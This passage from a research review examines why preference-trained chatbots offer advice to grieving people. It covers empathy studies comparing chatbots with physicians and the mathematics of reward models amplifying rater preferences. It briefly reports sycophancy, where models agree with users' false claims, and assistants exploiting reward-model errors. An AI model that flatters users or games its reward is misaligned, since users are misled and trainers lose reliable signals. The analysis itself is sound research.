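Observers may not do so well when they rate answers, however. Thinking of something kind to say is a different task from choosing between two finished answers. A rater who would never have thought of writing to the dead father might still be impressed to see it in one of the answers. Raters may also be working through dozens of comparisons under instructions to choose the more helpful answer, and an answer that offers steps looks helpful. Lehman and colleagues, by contrast, asked about support for the bereaved, so their respondents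 were unlikely to overlook the grief.

The evidence from the bereaved has limits too. The study counted what they mentioned most often, which may not be what hurt or helped most. "You should get out more" also sounds different from a chatbot than from a sister who has been calling every day. Her brother might disappoint her by ignoring it, but he can close a chatbot's list and forget it. He may, however, have already heard the same suggestions from six people, and a rater who sees only one message and two answers would not know that.

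### Whether support should fit the problem

The results on missed promotions and on bereavement may not conflict. In 1990 the psychologists Carolyn Cutrona and Daniel Russell proposed that the best kind of support depends partly on whether the person can control the source of stress. In their view, people benefit more from information and practical help when they can control it, and more from comfort when they can't. Later tests have given this idea only mixed support, but it would explain why advice could help someone with a difficult manager and irritate a widow.

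On this account, the raters in the *Emotion* studies were responding sensibly to problems people can do something about. A reward model trained on their ratings would go wrong only if it scored suggestions just as highly after a death. But a death also brings tasks the bereaved person can control, so a rater who wants to match the answer to the problem must first decide which part of the situation the message is about.

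### When unsolicited advice counts as a mistake

Some recent research treats unsolicited advice as an error from the outset. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) built Lend an Ear, a platform where people practise comforting a language model that plays someone in trouble. The 968 participants each had three short text conversations. The model's character had lost a job, missed a promotion, felt unappreciated at work, had a parent with cancer or was grieving for a parent who had just died. The last is an irreversible loss, very close to the man's situation.

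GPT-4o rated the participants on six kinds of behaviour. The overall score adds the ratings for encouraging the other person to say more, validating their emotions and showing understanding, then subtracts the ratings for giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself and dismissing emotions. Kumar and colleagues define unsolicited advice as guidance offered without first asking whether the other person wants it. By this standard, answer A's five steps would lower its score, however sensible each one was.

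About 22% of the participants' messages contained mistakes that the researchers were looking for, which included giving advice, being dismissive ("You just need to move on") and talking about themselves. Feedback from an AI coach reduced advice-giving by 0.57 standard deviations compared with a control group. Two short videos of a human expert, about a minute and a half in total, had almost the same effect. People can therefore learn quite quickly to give less advice, which suggests that many had not realised it might be unwelcome.

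The recipients were language models, so none of this shows that people disliked the advice. Kumar and colleagues told the models to act like people who wanted to feel heard and understood, which made advice the wrong answer by design. The scoring system would not suit a bereaved person who wanted to know how to register a death.

In the follow-up experiment, 150 real observers compared pairs of conversations about the same kind of trouble and judged which one would make someone sharing a trouble feel more heard. When the scores differed by one point, they chose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They chose it 73% of the time when the gap was five points and 93% when it was ten. A curve fitted to all the choices gives lower figures for the two larger gaps, 65% and 79%. On the scale, which runs from −12 to 12, a ten-point gap separates a very good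 conversation from a poor one.

Observers tended to favour conversations that scored well on a measure that penalises unsolicited advice, which counts against the claim that raters always prefer solutions. But the experiment can't show that they objected to the advice itself, because conversations with less advice usually had other strengths, and none of the six scores alone predicted when observers would agree with the model's judgments.

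The wording of the question probably also affected the observers' choices. "Which would make someone feel more heard?" directs attention to listening. The same observer might choose differently from the same pair if a developer asked "Which answer is more helpful?" In that case, the preference that training passes on would depend on the instructions as well as the raters.

Kumar and colleagues also had four models take the supporter's role, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models scored highly, but their replies were much more alike than people's. When assigned to give support, recent models can evidently comfort someone in a way that this scoring system rewards, but this doesn't show how they would answer the man if he wrote to them without any instructions.

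### Practical help for the bereaved

Many grieving people want practical help, which is compatible with disliking advice. A widow may resent being told to stay busy and still be glad when someone explains how to transfer the electricity account. Under Stroebe and Schut's dual process model, the same person might want comfort and instructions at different times of the same day.

Studies of older people offer some evidence for this, but not much. According to *Self-Help Groups for Older Bereaved Spouses*, two of the best predictors of coping poorly in the long run are having no opportunity to share thoughts and feelings with others and not keeping busy. Listening helps with the first, and suggesting something like a local lunch club might help with the second. A rater who always preferred answers without practical steps would overlook the need to keep busy.

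*Bereaved older adults who seek early professional help* (1992) covers 339 people aged 50 or over who had lost a spouse. Only 39 had received professional help, most often from clergy. These 39 reported slightly weaker practical skills than the others and were slightly less able to find resources, so some of them may have needed help with everyday tasks. But they were also more depressed and in poorer health, and either could have led them to seek help.

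Practical help also differs from practical advice. Walker says of friends, "We don't just suggest the walk, we go on it." When a neighbour collects the children from school, the bereaved parent has one less task, but a chatbot that suggests asking a neighbour gives the parent a phone call to make. Chatbots can do some tasks themselves, such as drafting a letter to the bank. An answer that does this may be more welcome than a list of five things to do, though a rater could reasonably call both practical.

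Even sympathetic observers of mild troubles are therefore poor substitutes for people with irreversible losses. Most people can imagine being passed over for a promotion, so if they like a suggestion for that situation, the person who was passed over may well like it too. It is harder to imagine what someone wants three weeks after a death, and what they want may change from day to day. Researchers know little about which words help even in ordinary conversations, as *What can I say to help you?* (2026) notes. It examines 114 conversations between strangers in which the recipients themselves judged the support they received.

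In the CNA commentary, the researchers who ran the *Emotion* studies recommend asking whether someone wants advice before offering any, and say that one manageable step may be more useful than a list. A friend or an assistant can ask the bereaved man and adjust to his reply, but a rater comparing two finished answers has to guess what he would have said.

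## What do the studies that rate chatbots as more empathic than physicians measure?

Medical researchers have often asked raters to read a stranger's message and judge two finished answers, one from a physician and one from a chatbot. Raters usually rate the chatbot's answer as more empathic. But most of the messages ask a medical question, so the results are better evidence of how raters respond to a long, polite written answer than of what a bereaved person needs.

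### Answers to strangers on Reddit

Much of this research follows *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). The researchers randomly selected 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where anyone can ask a medical question and volunteers answer. Moderators check the volunteers' credentials, and a verified physician had replied to each question in October 2022. That December, the researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

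Five licensed health professionals, all co-authors of the paper, judged the answers, with three of them assessing each question. They read the question and both answers in random order, without knowing which was the chatbot's, and chose the better one. They then rated the quality of the information and, as the only measure of empathy, "the empathy or bedside manner provided" on a five-point scale from "not empathetic" to "very empathetic".

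The raters preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 judgments. After averaging the three raters' scores, the researchers counted 45.1% of the chatbot's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, against 4.6% of the physicians'. The average score was 3.65 for the chatbot and 2.15 for the physicians, so the typical chatbot answer fell a little short of "empathetic".

The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' averaged 52. One person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The physician replied in three sentences that it sounded like the person would be fine, and that they should flush the eye and could call Poison Control. The chatbot said it was sorry to hear about the accident, explained how to rinse the eye for 15 minutes, listed signs that they should see a doctor, and added that blindness was unlikely. The raters gave the physician 2.33 for empathy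 and the chatbot 4.67.

Both of those answers gave advice, so a choice between them cannot show whether raters prefer answers with advice to answers without it. Thorough advice also did not always score high for empathy. The chatbot's answer about a bump on the head, which was mostly a list of warning signs, scored 4.67, but a similar answer about rectal bleeding scored 2.00.

Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have mistaken length for empathy. When they looked only at physicians' replies longer than the median, raters still preferred the chatbot 71.4% of the time, and 62.0% of the time for the longest quarter. But that quarter began at 62 words, less than a third of the chatbot's average, so this check did not compare answers of similar length.

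### Which features went with high ratings

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) used 65 of the same questions in a study of 1,454 people in the United States, who each read one question and one answer and imagined being the patient. They also rated the chatbot's answers as more empathic (3.25 versus 2.60), so the original result did not depend only on the opinions of five co-authors. They gave higher ratings to answers they believed a physician had written, whoever actually wrote them. This fits Yin, Jia and Wakslak's finding that an AI label makes people feel less heard.

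To find out what the ratings reflected, Ruben and colleagues had research assistants score each answer for 13 features. The assistants did not know that a chatbot had written any of the answers. The chatbot's answers contained more validation, reassurance and step-by-step structure, and the physicians' answers seemed much more hurried.

The researchers then grouped features that tended to occur together and tested which groups predicted empathy ratings. The chatbot's answers scored higher when they contained more reassurance, validation, praise and attentive listening. They also scored higher when they seemed unhurried and collaborative. Step-by-step guidance and directive wording did not predict the ratings. The most direct evidence therefore suggests that advice did not make the chatbot seem empathic.

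However, the evidence is limited to 65 answers, and the groups of features explained only 22% of the variation in the chatbot's ratings. The result also differed for physicians, whose empathy ratings rose when their replies were structured and encouraged the patient to follow up. Many of the physicians' replies were so short that a clear set of steps may have been a sign of effort.

Ruben and colleagues also excluded replies that asked for more information, because these implied that the conversation had continued. Only 12 of the original 195 exchanges contained such a reply, but excluding them means the comparison provides little evidence about answers that end with a question, as answer B does.

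### The pooled result

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that used real patients' messages or conversations. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher than the health professionals for empathy. Combining the 13 studies that had suitable data gave a standardised mean difference of 0.87 in favour of AI (95% interval 0.54 to 1.20).

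A standardised difference lets researchers combine studies that used different scales. It is the gap between the average chatbot score and the average human score, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. A result of 0 would mean no difference. Howcroft and colleagues translate 0.87 into a 73% chance that a chatbot's answer would seem more empathic than a professional's, or a lead of roughly two points on a ten-point scale. The interval, which shows the uncertainty about the average, lies entirely above zero.

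The results behind the average vary widely, and nearly all of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance (heterogeneity was 97%). The table gives each study's standardised difference, with negative figures favouring the human.

| Subject of the messages | Model | Raters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to a hospital | GPT-4 | Laypeople and professionals | 2.08 |
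| General health, Reddit | GPT-3.5 | Professionals | 1.91 |
| General health, German website | GPT-4 | Patients and professionals | 1.44 |
| Laboratory results | GPT-4 | Professionals | 1.44 |
| Thyroid conditions | GPT-4 | Patients and professionals | 1.42 |
| Mental health, Reddit | GPT-4 | Psychology student and intern | 0.97 |
| Breast reconstruction | GPT-4 | Medical students | 0.83 |
| Autism | GPT-4 | Professionals | 0.80 |
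| Hospital reception | GPT-3.5 | Laypeople and professionals | 0.79 |
| Internal medicine | GPT-4 | Professionals | 0.48 |
| Lupus | GPT-4 | Patients and professionals | 0.23 |
| Multiple sclerosis | GPT-3.5 | Patients | 0.15 |
| Dermatology | GPT-3.5 | Laypeople and professionals | −0.99 |

Fourteen of the 15 studies measured empathy with unvalidated tools, usually a single question. The multiple sclerosis study used the CARE scale, a validated ten-item questionnaire about qualities such as listening and understanding. It found the smallest lead for a chatbot, 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50. The small lead may have little to do with the questionnaire, because the study also differed from most others in using patients as raters and testing only four questions.

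The raters in all 15 studies were observers judging answers to other people's messages. Some were patients with the relevant illness, and a person with lupus may know better than a medical student what another lupus patient wants to hear. But even for these raters, the answers did not affect their own lives.

The human replies may also have set a low standard. A physician who spends a few minutes answering strangers on Reddit has less reason to be warm than one who will see the patient again. Only two of the 15 studies used replies that professionals had written to their own patients, with access to their records. In one, the dermatologists were rated more empathic than the chatbot, and in the other, on internal medicine, GPT-4 led by a fairly small 0.48.

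Answer length also complicates the comparison. In the breast reconstruction study, medical students rated ChatGPT's full answers as more empathic than the clinicians' answers, but their empathy ratings for its brief answers did not differ significantly from those for the clinicians' answers. The study was small, so it could have missed a modest difference.

The models in the pooled analysis are also old. GPT-3.5 had a lead of 0.51, with an interval that included zero, and GPT-4 had a lead of 1.03. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on health questions from Reddit. Physicians' replies again drew more negative ratings than the models' replies on empathy and almost everything else. GPT-5 drew more negative ratings for empathy than Gemini did, but the advantage over brief forum replies extends to these 2025 models.

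Raters may recognise chatbot answers even when they aren't told who wrote them. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared answers to questions about medicines, one evaluator recognised 69 of 70 chatbot answers as AI and the other two recognised all 70. Raters who recognise an answer as AI may be rating it partly on what they think of AI.

### The two exceptions in dermatology

One of the two dermatology studies tested Med-PaLM 2, a model built for medical questions. Researchers counted statements of appreciation, acknowledgement and compassion in the transcripts instead of asking for empathy ratings. The clinicians made more of these statements overall, though the model expressed compassion more often. The model may have done worse partly because nobody had instructed it to be empathic, but Howcroft and colleagues note that the other studies did not instruct their chatbots to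 emphasise empathy either.

In the other study, dermatologists' replies to their own patients scored higher than GPT-3.5's. Physician raters clearly favoured the dermatologists. Other raters leaned the same way, but that difference could have been due to chance. Howcroft and colleagues list this study as excluded from their pooled analysis, but their figures for GPT-3.5 include it, and they reach their total of 13 studies only by counting it.

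Two studies are not enough to show that skin complaints are a special case. The dermatologists in one study knew their patients, which may be why they did better, and the other study measured empathy differently from the rest.

### A second review

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), a review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR), covers ten studies and pools four of them. It reports a difference of 1.02 in favour of AI, with an interval from 0.44 to 1.60 and heterogeneity of 73%.

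Six of the ten studies also appear in the earlier review, so this is not independent confirmation. The JMIR review also gives two different lists of the four studies it pooled. One includes a study of inflammatory bowel disease that found no difference in empathy, with scores of 3.98 for ChatGPT and 3.95 for specialists. The other has Ayers and colleagues in its place, and fits the pooled figure better. Howcroft and colleagues calculated differences of 1.44, 0.80 and 0.15 for the three studies on both lists, and adding a study with no difference should give an average well below 1.

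The bowel disease study also included some excerpts from consultations with several turns, and raters found ChatGPT less empathic than the physicians in these. Chatbots may do better with a single long answer than in an exchange where the patient's next message reveals what the last answer missed.

The JMIR review also describes some evidence that careless human replies are not the only reason chatbots are rated as more empathic. In four experiments with 556 participants in total, people found supportive messages from AI more compassionate than those from expert counsellors, even when they knew which messages AI had written.

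### Patients as raters

The German study in the table, *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, used patients as raters and still found a large lead for the chatbot. The researchers took 100 real questions from a public website, 20 each from trauma surgery, general surgery, ear, nose and throat medicine, paediatrics and internal medicine, and told ChatGPT to write as if it were a physician. According to the JMIR review, 64 patients rated its answers 4.18 for empathy on average and the experts' answers 2.70.

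The patients could not tell which answers physicians considered potentially harmful, and they rated even those answers highly. Readers can therefore like an answer while missing a serious fault in it, and raters might overlook a promise of closure in the same way. The finding is no reason to prefer the experts, who gave more potentially harmful answers than ChatGPT did.

The chatbot was not rated more empathic than physicians in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a study of messages from people with cancer. A panel of patients rated answers from both. For messages that called for patient education, both had a median empathy score of 4, but the physicians' scores ranged higher. For messages that called for medical decisions, the panel rated about 49% of the chatbot's answers as untrustworthy or only slightly trustworthy, compared with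 7% of the physicians'.

Howcroft and colleagues say patients in the multiple sclerosis study did not know which answers came from ChatGPT, but the JMIR review says they did. If they knew, the AI label may have hidden some of the chatbot's advantage.

Patients who rate answers to other people's questions are not the recipients of those answers. Someone with cancer might find an answer to a stranger kind, but find the same answer too general a week later, when her own scan results arrive. Yin, Jia and Wakslak collected ratings from recipients, but not in a medical setting. Howcroft and colleagues call for research with patients who receive the answers themselves.

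### A formula that people like

The study by Gueorguieva and colleagues helps explain why people find such answers empathic. The researchers identified ten tactics that writers use to express empathy, marked them in answers to Reddit posts by people seeking support, and looked for a common order. The table shows each tactic's place in the sequence that best described the models' answers.

| Tactic | What the writer does | Place in the sequence |
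|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | Shares a reaction, such as "I'm so sorry" | Opening, and between blocks of advice |
| Paraphrasing | Restates the person's situation or feelings | Opening, and within blocks of advice |
| Validation | Treats the feelings as normal or justified | Opening, and between blocks of advice |
| Empowerment | Praises the person's strength or ability | After the opening, and between blocks of advice |
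| Advice | Suggests something to do | Blocks after the opening |
| Information | Offers facts or resources | Blocks after the opening |
| Reappraisal | Suggests another way to see the situation | Between blocks of advice |
| Self-disclosure | Describes a similar experience | None |
| Assistance | Offers personal help | None |
| Questioning | Asks about the person's situation or feelings | None |

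The sequence often opens with sympathy, then restates the problem and validates the person's feelings. Advice and information follow, then comfort or encouragement, and the cycle may repeat. Versions of this sequence matched 83% of answers from GPT-4 Turbo, 85% from Llama 3.1 and 90% from Qwen 2.5, but only 40% of human answers. In the model answers that matched, the sequence made up 85 to 92% of the content. Match rates were somewhat lower for three newer models answering 1,000 other posts, at 60 to 83%, compared with 6% for popular Reddit comments on those posts.

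Answer A follows this formula closely. It begins with condolences, moves to advice, and ends with a promise of peace, which Gueorguieva and colleagues would class as reappraisal because it is an optimistic view of the future. Answer B ends with a question. Questions were rare in the models' answers, appearing in between 1% and 11% of those to the first set of posts.

The match rates do not show how often models gave advice, because information or more paraphrasing can take the place of advice in the sequence. The researchers counted advice separately and found it in 89 to 99% of the models' answers to the first set of posts, and in 55 to 81% of the newer models' answers to the second. All the models had instructions to be empathic, act as a peer supporter and write 100 to 150 words, so an assistant without these instructions might give advice more or less often.

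On the first set of posts, raters gave the models between 4.14 and 4.20 out of 5 for empathy and the human writers 3.71. The human writers had degrees in psychology or related fields, and were paid and told to write the best empathic answer they could. Their answers averaged 234 words, as long as GPT-4 Turbo's and longer than the other two models', and 88.6% of the human answers contained advice.

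Neither length nor the presence of advice therefore seems enough to explain why people preferred the models' answers. The order of the tactics might matter, or the models might have phrased each one better. Gueorguieva and colleagues did not test which tactics raised the ratings. The experiments on everyday troubles found that specific suggestions helped, but they did not cover irreversible losses.

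### How close these ratings are to preference data

Ayers and colleagues first asked their raters which answer was better, and developers often ask the same question in preference training. Raters chose the long, considerate answer nearly four times out of five, so similar judgments would probably teach an assistant to write such answers.

In preference training, however, raters usually choose between two answers from models. Both are likely to be polite and fairly long, so raters would seldom see a difference as large as 52 words against 211. Their choice would depend on smaller differences, such as an extra line of sympathy or an extra step of advice. If Ruben and colleagues' results also held in training, the extra sympathy would make an answer seem more empathic, but the extra step would not.

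Raters may find one answer more empathic and still prefer another. In the autism study, professionals rated ChatGPT's answers higher for empathy but found the physicians' answers slightly more useful. They chose the physicians' answers 46.9% of the time and ChatGPT's 34.9%, with most of the remaining choices going to a second chatbot. If raters in preference training also put usefulness first, they could reward advice even when it didn't raise an answer's empathy score.

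### Messages about death

It is unclear whether any of the 195 questions in the original study concerned an irreversible loss, because Ayers and colleagues do not break them down by topic. The six examples they print are about a swallowed toothpick, a head injury, bleach in the eye, a lump, rectal bleeding and a lingering cough. Ruben and colleagues print an example closer to a tragic situation, in which a 28-year-old man suspected that he had a narrowed aorta and had read that people who go untreated live to 35 on average. But he might not have had the condition, and surgeons can treat it.

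None of the 15 studies in the earlier review focused on bereavement. Two used Reddit posts about cancer and mental health. Some of those posts may well have come from people who were dying or grieving, but the review does not report separate results for such posts.

The closest comparison is *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, which used scenarios of end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. Thirty health professionals rated the texts, and about 43% of the physicians' texts and 42% of the AI's scored at least 4 for empathy, so the AI had no advantage in these scenarios. The physicians may also have taken more care than volunteers on Reddit, and the scenarios came from a single hospital.

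When physicians revised the AI's drafts, the share rose to 85%. Comparing the drafts with the revisions could show whether the physicians removed suggestions, said more plainly that the patient would die, or made some other change that the raters valued.

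## How can a reward model turn a modest preference into a fixed habit?

A slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in two ways. Training can exaggerate it, so that an assistant gives a kind of answer nine times out of ten when raters chose it only two times out of three. A reward model can also apply the preference to messages where raters did not have it. Two formulas show how this could happen to answers about loss. Experiments have found that training can exaggerate preferences for lists and bold text, but nobody seems to have tested whether a preference for solutions spreads to messages about loss.

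### From choices to scores

The formula that converts the gap between two scores into the chance of a preference usually comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

P(A over B) is the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, r(A) and r(B) are their scores, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The formula is called the logistic function, and its graph is S-shaped. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a lead of 1 point gives it 73%, and a lead of 2 points gives it 88%.

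Developers know which answers raters chose but not the scores, so training infers the scores from the choices. If raters choose A over B 70% of the time, the gap in scores that fits best is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85. Adding ten points to both scores would fit equally well, so the choices can be used to compare only answers to the same message.

### From scores to behaviour

In the next stage, training looks for the assistant with the highest value of this quantity:

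average score − b × distance from the reference model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as the assistant's probabilities for different answers move away from the reference model's. The number b sets how heavily training penalises that distance. The best possible assistant under this rule has an exact formula:

new probability of y = reference probability of y × e^(r(y)/b) / Z

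Here y is any answer to the message, r(y) is its score, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1. If there are only two kinds of answer, each with a single score, the formula becomes simpler:

new odds = old odds × e^(gap/b)

The odds are the share of one kind of answer divided by the share of the other, and the gap is the difference between their scores.

The size of the penalty, b, determines how much training exaggerates the raters' preference. Suppose the reference model gives the two kinds of answer equally often and raters choose the first kind 70% of the time. With b = 1, the assistant also gives the first kind 70% of the time. With b = 0.5 it does so 84% of the time, and with b = 0.25, 97%.

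The size of the scores matters in the same way. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that doubling every score has the same effect as halving b. Two reward models could therefore agree on which answer is better in every pair and still train very different assistants. A test that only counts how often a reward model picks the right answer would give both the same result.

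### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 95% of the comparisons concern solvable problems, and raters choose the solution-oriented answer in 70% of them. The other 5% concern losses, and raters choose the solution-oriented answer in only 40% of those. Before preference training, the assistant gives solution-oriented answers to 30% of messages about loss.

Suppose also that the reward model cannot distinguish losses from solvable problems. It learns the overall rate:

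0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 40% = 68.5%

That rate corresponds to a gap of about 0.78 in favour of solutions. With b = 0.5, training multiplies the odds by e^(0.78/0.5), or about 4.7, which raises them from 0.43 (30 to 70) to about 2.03. Solution-oriented answers to losses therefore rise from 30% to about 67%, even though most raters rejected them.

A reward model that could distinguish losses from other situations would instead learn the 40% rate, which corresponds to a gap of about −0.41. The same training would then reduce the share of losses that get solution-oriented answers to about 16%. The table shows this share under different penalties.

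| Penalty b | Reward model that cannot distinguish losses | Reward model that can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 91% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.7% |

A weaker penalty increases the reward model's effect, whether its scores are accurate or mistaken. Strong training therefore explains the habit only if the reward model also scores replies to loss higher when they offer solutions.

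The first column illustrates a general result proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023). The paper uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but that the reward model does not receive. When there is hidden context, the model ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the alternatives across all the hidden cases. The proof assumes unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not solve the problem.

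Their example is an invented chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users have well-off parents and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms the few who need it. Bereaved users could be a similar minority, but the man's message says that his father has died, so that fact is hidden only if the reward model fails to use it. The reward model has no information about whether the rater has lost a parent. If raters who have lost one choose differently from those who haven't, an ordinary reward model can only learn a mixture of their preferences.

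### What the example leaves out

The example gives every solution-oriented answer the same score, but real scores vary. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses varying scores with the same exponential formula (its β is 1/b). A behaviour becomes more common if the answers that show it have a higher average value of e^(r/b) than the rest. This average gives extra weight to very high scores, especially when b is small. A few solution-oriented answers with exceptional scores could therefore make such answers more common overall, even if their mean score were lower than that of the rest.

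The result also shows that the starting share matters, because the change is proportional to the share of answers that show the behaviour multiplied by the share that don't. The change is therefore small when either kind of answer is very rare. If the assistant in the example had started with solution-oriented answers to 1% of losses instead of 30%, the same mistaken reward model would have raised that share to less than 5%. Whether training produces a strong habit would therefore depend partly on what the assistant had already learned from example answers or its original training text.

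Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on sycophancy. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had another model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

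So the gap in scores predicted which way behaviour moved. This supports the inference from the reward model's preferences to the assistant's behaviour, though agreeing with a false statement about history is quite different from offering practical steps to a bereaved son.

The example also assumes that training reaches the best possible assistant. In practice, training may stop before then, or the assistant may exploit errors in the reward model that neither formula describes.

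### Whether reward models take account of the message

The most doubtful assumption is that the reward model cannot distinguish a message about a death from one about a leaking boiler. Reward models receive the message along with the answer, and several tests suggest that the message affects their scores.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tests one reward model from the open Skywork family. The test changed only the race or gender mentioned in a message, then scored the same answer under both versions. Answers scored slightly higher with the message that had prompted them, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. A reward model that scored only the answer, without regard to the message, would have given identical scores.

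The effect is much larger when the messages have nothing in common. In *Poolwise* (2026), the same reward model scored answers an average of 3.16 points higher when they were paired with their own message than with a random one. But the gap fell to 0.51 when the researchers removed the marker that ends the chat format, so even a formatting detail can change how much the message affects the score.

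It is easier to notice that an answer is off topic than to notice that it suits the wrong kind of situation. *RMGAP* (2026) tests something closer to the second skill, using messages that each ask for a particular style, such as a precise legal definition of armed robbery or an explanation for a workshop with teenagers. Three Skywork models averaged between about 65% and 70%, often missing preferences that the message stated outright. The man in the example states none, so the reader has to infer what he wants from the fact that his father is dead.

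Real reward models are therefore probably somewhere between the table's two columns. If the invented reward model's gap for losses were midway between 0.78 and −0.41, solution-oriented answers would still rise, from 30% to about 38%. They would start to fall only if the gap moved about two-thirds of the way towards the raters' real view of losses.

Researchers could measure this by scoring the same two replies to two versions of the man's message, one in which his father is alive and one in which his father is dead. One reply would urge him to write his father a letter, and the other would only acknowledge the rift between them. A reward model that had learned the distinction should favor the letter less, or not at all, when the father is dead. The comparison has to use the difference between the two replies' scores rather than the letter's own score, because scores for different messages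 aren't comparable.

### Lists, length and tone

The best evidence of exaggeration concerns how answers look. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested several features, each with 200 pairs of answers that were identical except that one had the feature. An evaluator that ignored the feature would choose each version about half the time. The table shows the percentage of wins for the version with the feature, counting a tie as half a win.

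| Evaluator | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as an automated judge | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 88.8 |
| Skywork-Critic | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 85.0 |
| Pairwise-model | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.3 | 47.8 |
| FsfairX | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 30.5 |
| ArmoRM | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 28.5 |
| Zephyr, scored through its own preference training | 50.0 | 26.5 | 72.0 | 21.0 |

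These evaluators are old, but their disagreements are informative. Five of the seven favoured lists and two were neutral. Only three clearly favoured an affirmative opening, such as the "Sure" in "Sure, here are five countries", and another three clearly penalised it. Affirmative openings of this kind have nothing to do with optimism, so this result, like the preference for cheerful answers that Arena found among its voters, is weak evidence about promises of peace to a bereaved man.

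Zhang and colleagues then tried to create such a bias. They took a dataset, removed every comparison that contained a list, and trained a reward model on the rest. This model chose lists 51% of the time. Adding roughly 500 comparisons in which the list always won, equal to 0.7% of the dataset's 71,600 or so pairs, raised that to 77.5%. The same proportion of comparisons favoring bold text raised the rate at which the model chose bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

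This result could support either side of the argument about loss. A few hundred comparisons can teach a reward model a strong preference, so even rare comparisons about loss might teach it to favour acknowledgement. But the added comparisons all agreed with one another, and nothing in the remaining data contradicted them. In the invented example, by contrast, raters disagree about losses, and there are 19 times as many comparisons about solvable problems, where most choices favour solutions.

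When the researchers used these reward models to choose training pairs for direct preference optimisation, the assistants also picked up the bias and used more bold text and lists than before. Reward models with a stronger bias had a larger effect. Methods in which the assistant keeps writing new answers for the reward model to score amplified the bias further. The explanation for solution-oriented answers requires a preference to pass from comparisons to the reward model and then to the assistant in this way, but this experiment shows that only for formatting.

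### How reward models differ from people

A model's preference for lists is an error only if people don't share it, so *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared models' preferences with people's on the same pairs of answers. It studied length, structure (such as a numbered list), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one of these features, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because both versions had been rewritten, a difference in their scores was less likely to come from the rewriting itself.

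Three people judged each of the 100 pairs for each feature. Four reward models and three automated judges evaluated the same answers. Overall, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time. For vague answers and jargon, the reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train the reward models. When only one answer in a pair had a structure such as a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. In the experiment, the models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time. This difference may not mean that a modest preference grew into a much stronger one, because people who judged the experimental pairs showed about as strong a preference for structure as the models did. The experimental pairs were alike in most other ways, whereas a structured answer in the training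 data could have lost because it was wrong or irrelevant.

Jargon is a better example of a reward model exaggerating a preference. In the training data, people chose the answer with more jargon only 54.4% of the time, but in the experiment the reward models favoured jargon far more than people did. Across all five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and being chosen was +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people. The models may have turned a slight imbalance in the data into a shortcut for judging quality, but the study didn't retrain them without that imbalance to check.

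### Which of these features resemble a solution

Structure comes closest, because advice is often written as a numbered list. But an answer could also use a numbered list to acknowledge what the man has lost: his father, the visit they had planned, and the chance to hear his father's side of the quarrel. And a test for lists would miss an answer that promised him closure in a single paragraph.

Length is a weaker match, though adding five steps makes an answer longer. The content of the extra words also matters. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) found that an automated judge favoured detailed answers over ordinary ones and ordinary ones over concise ones, but that repeating the same answer three times made it less likely to win. If reward models behave like this judge, answer B may score badly because it contains little information,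 and the steps in answer A may score well because they add some.

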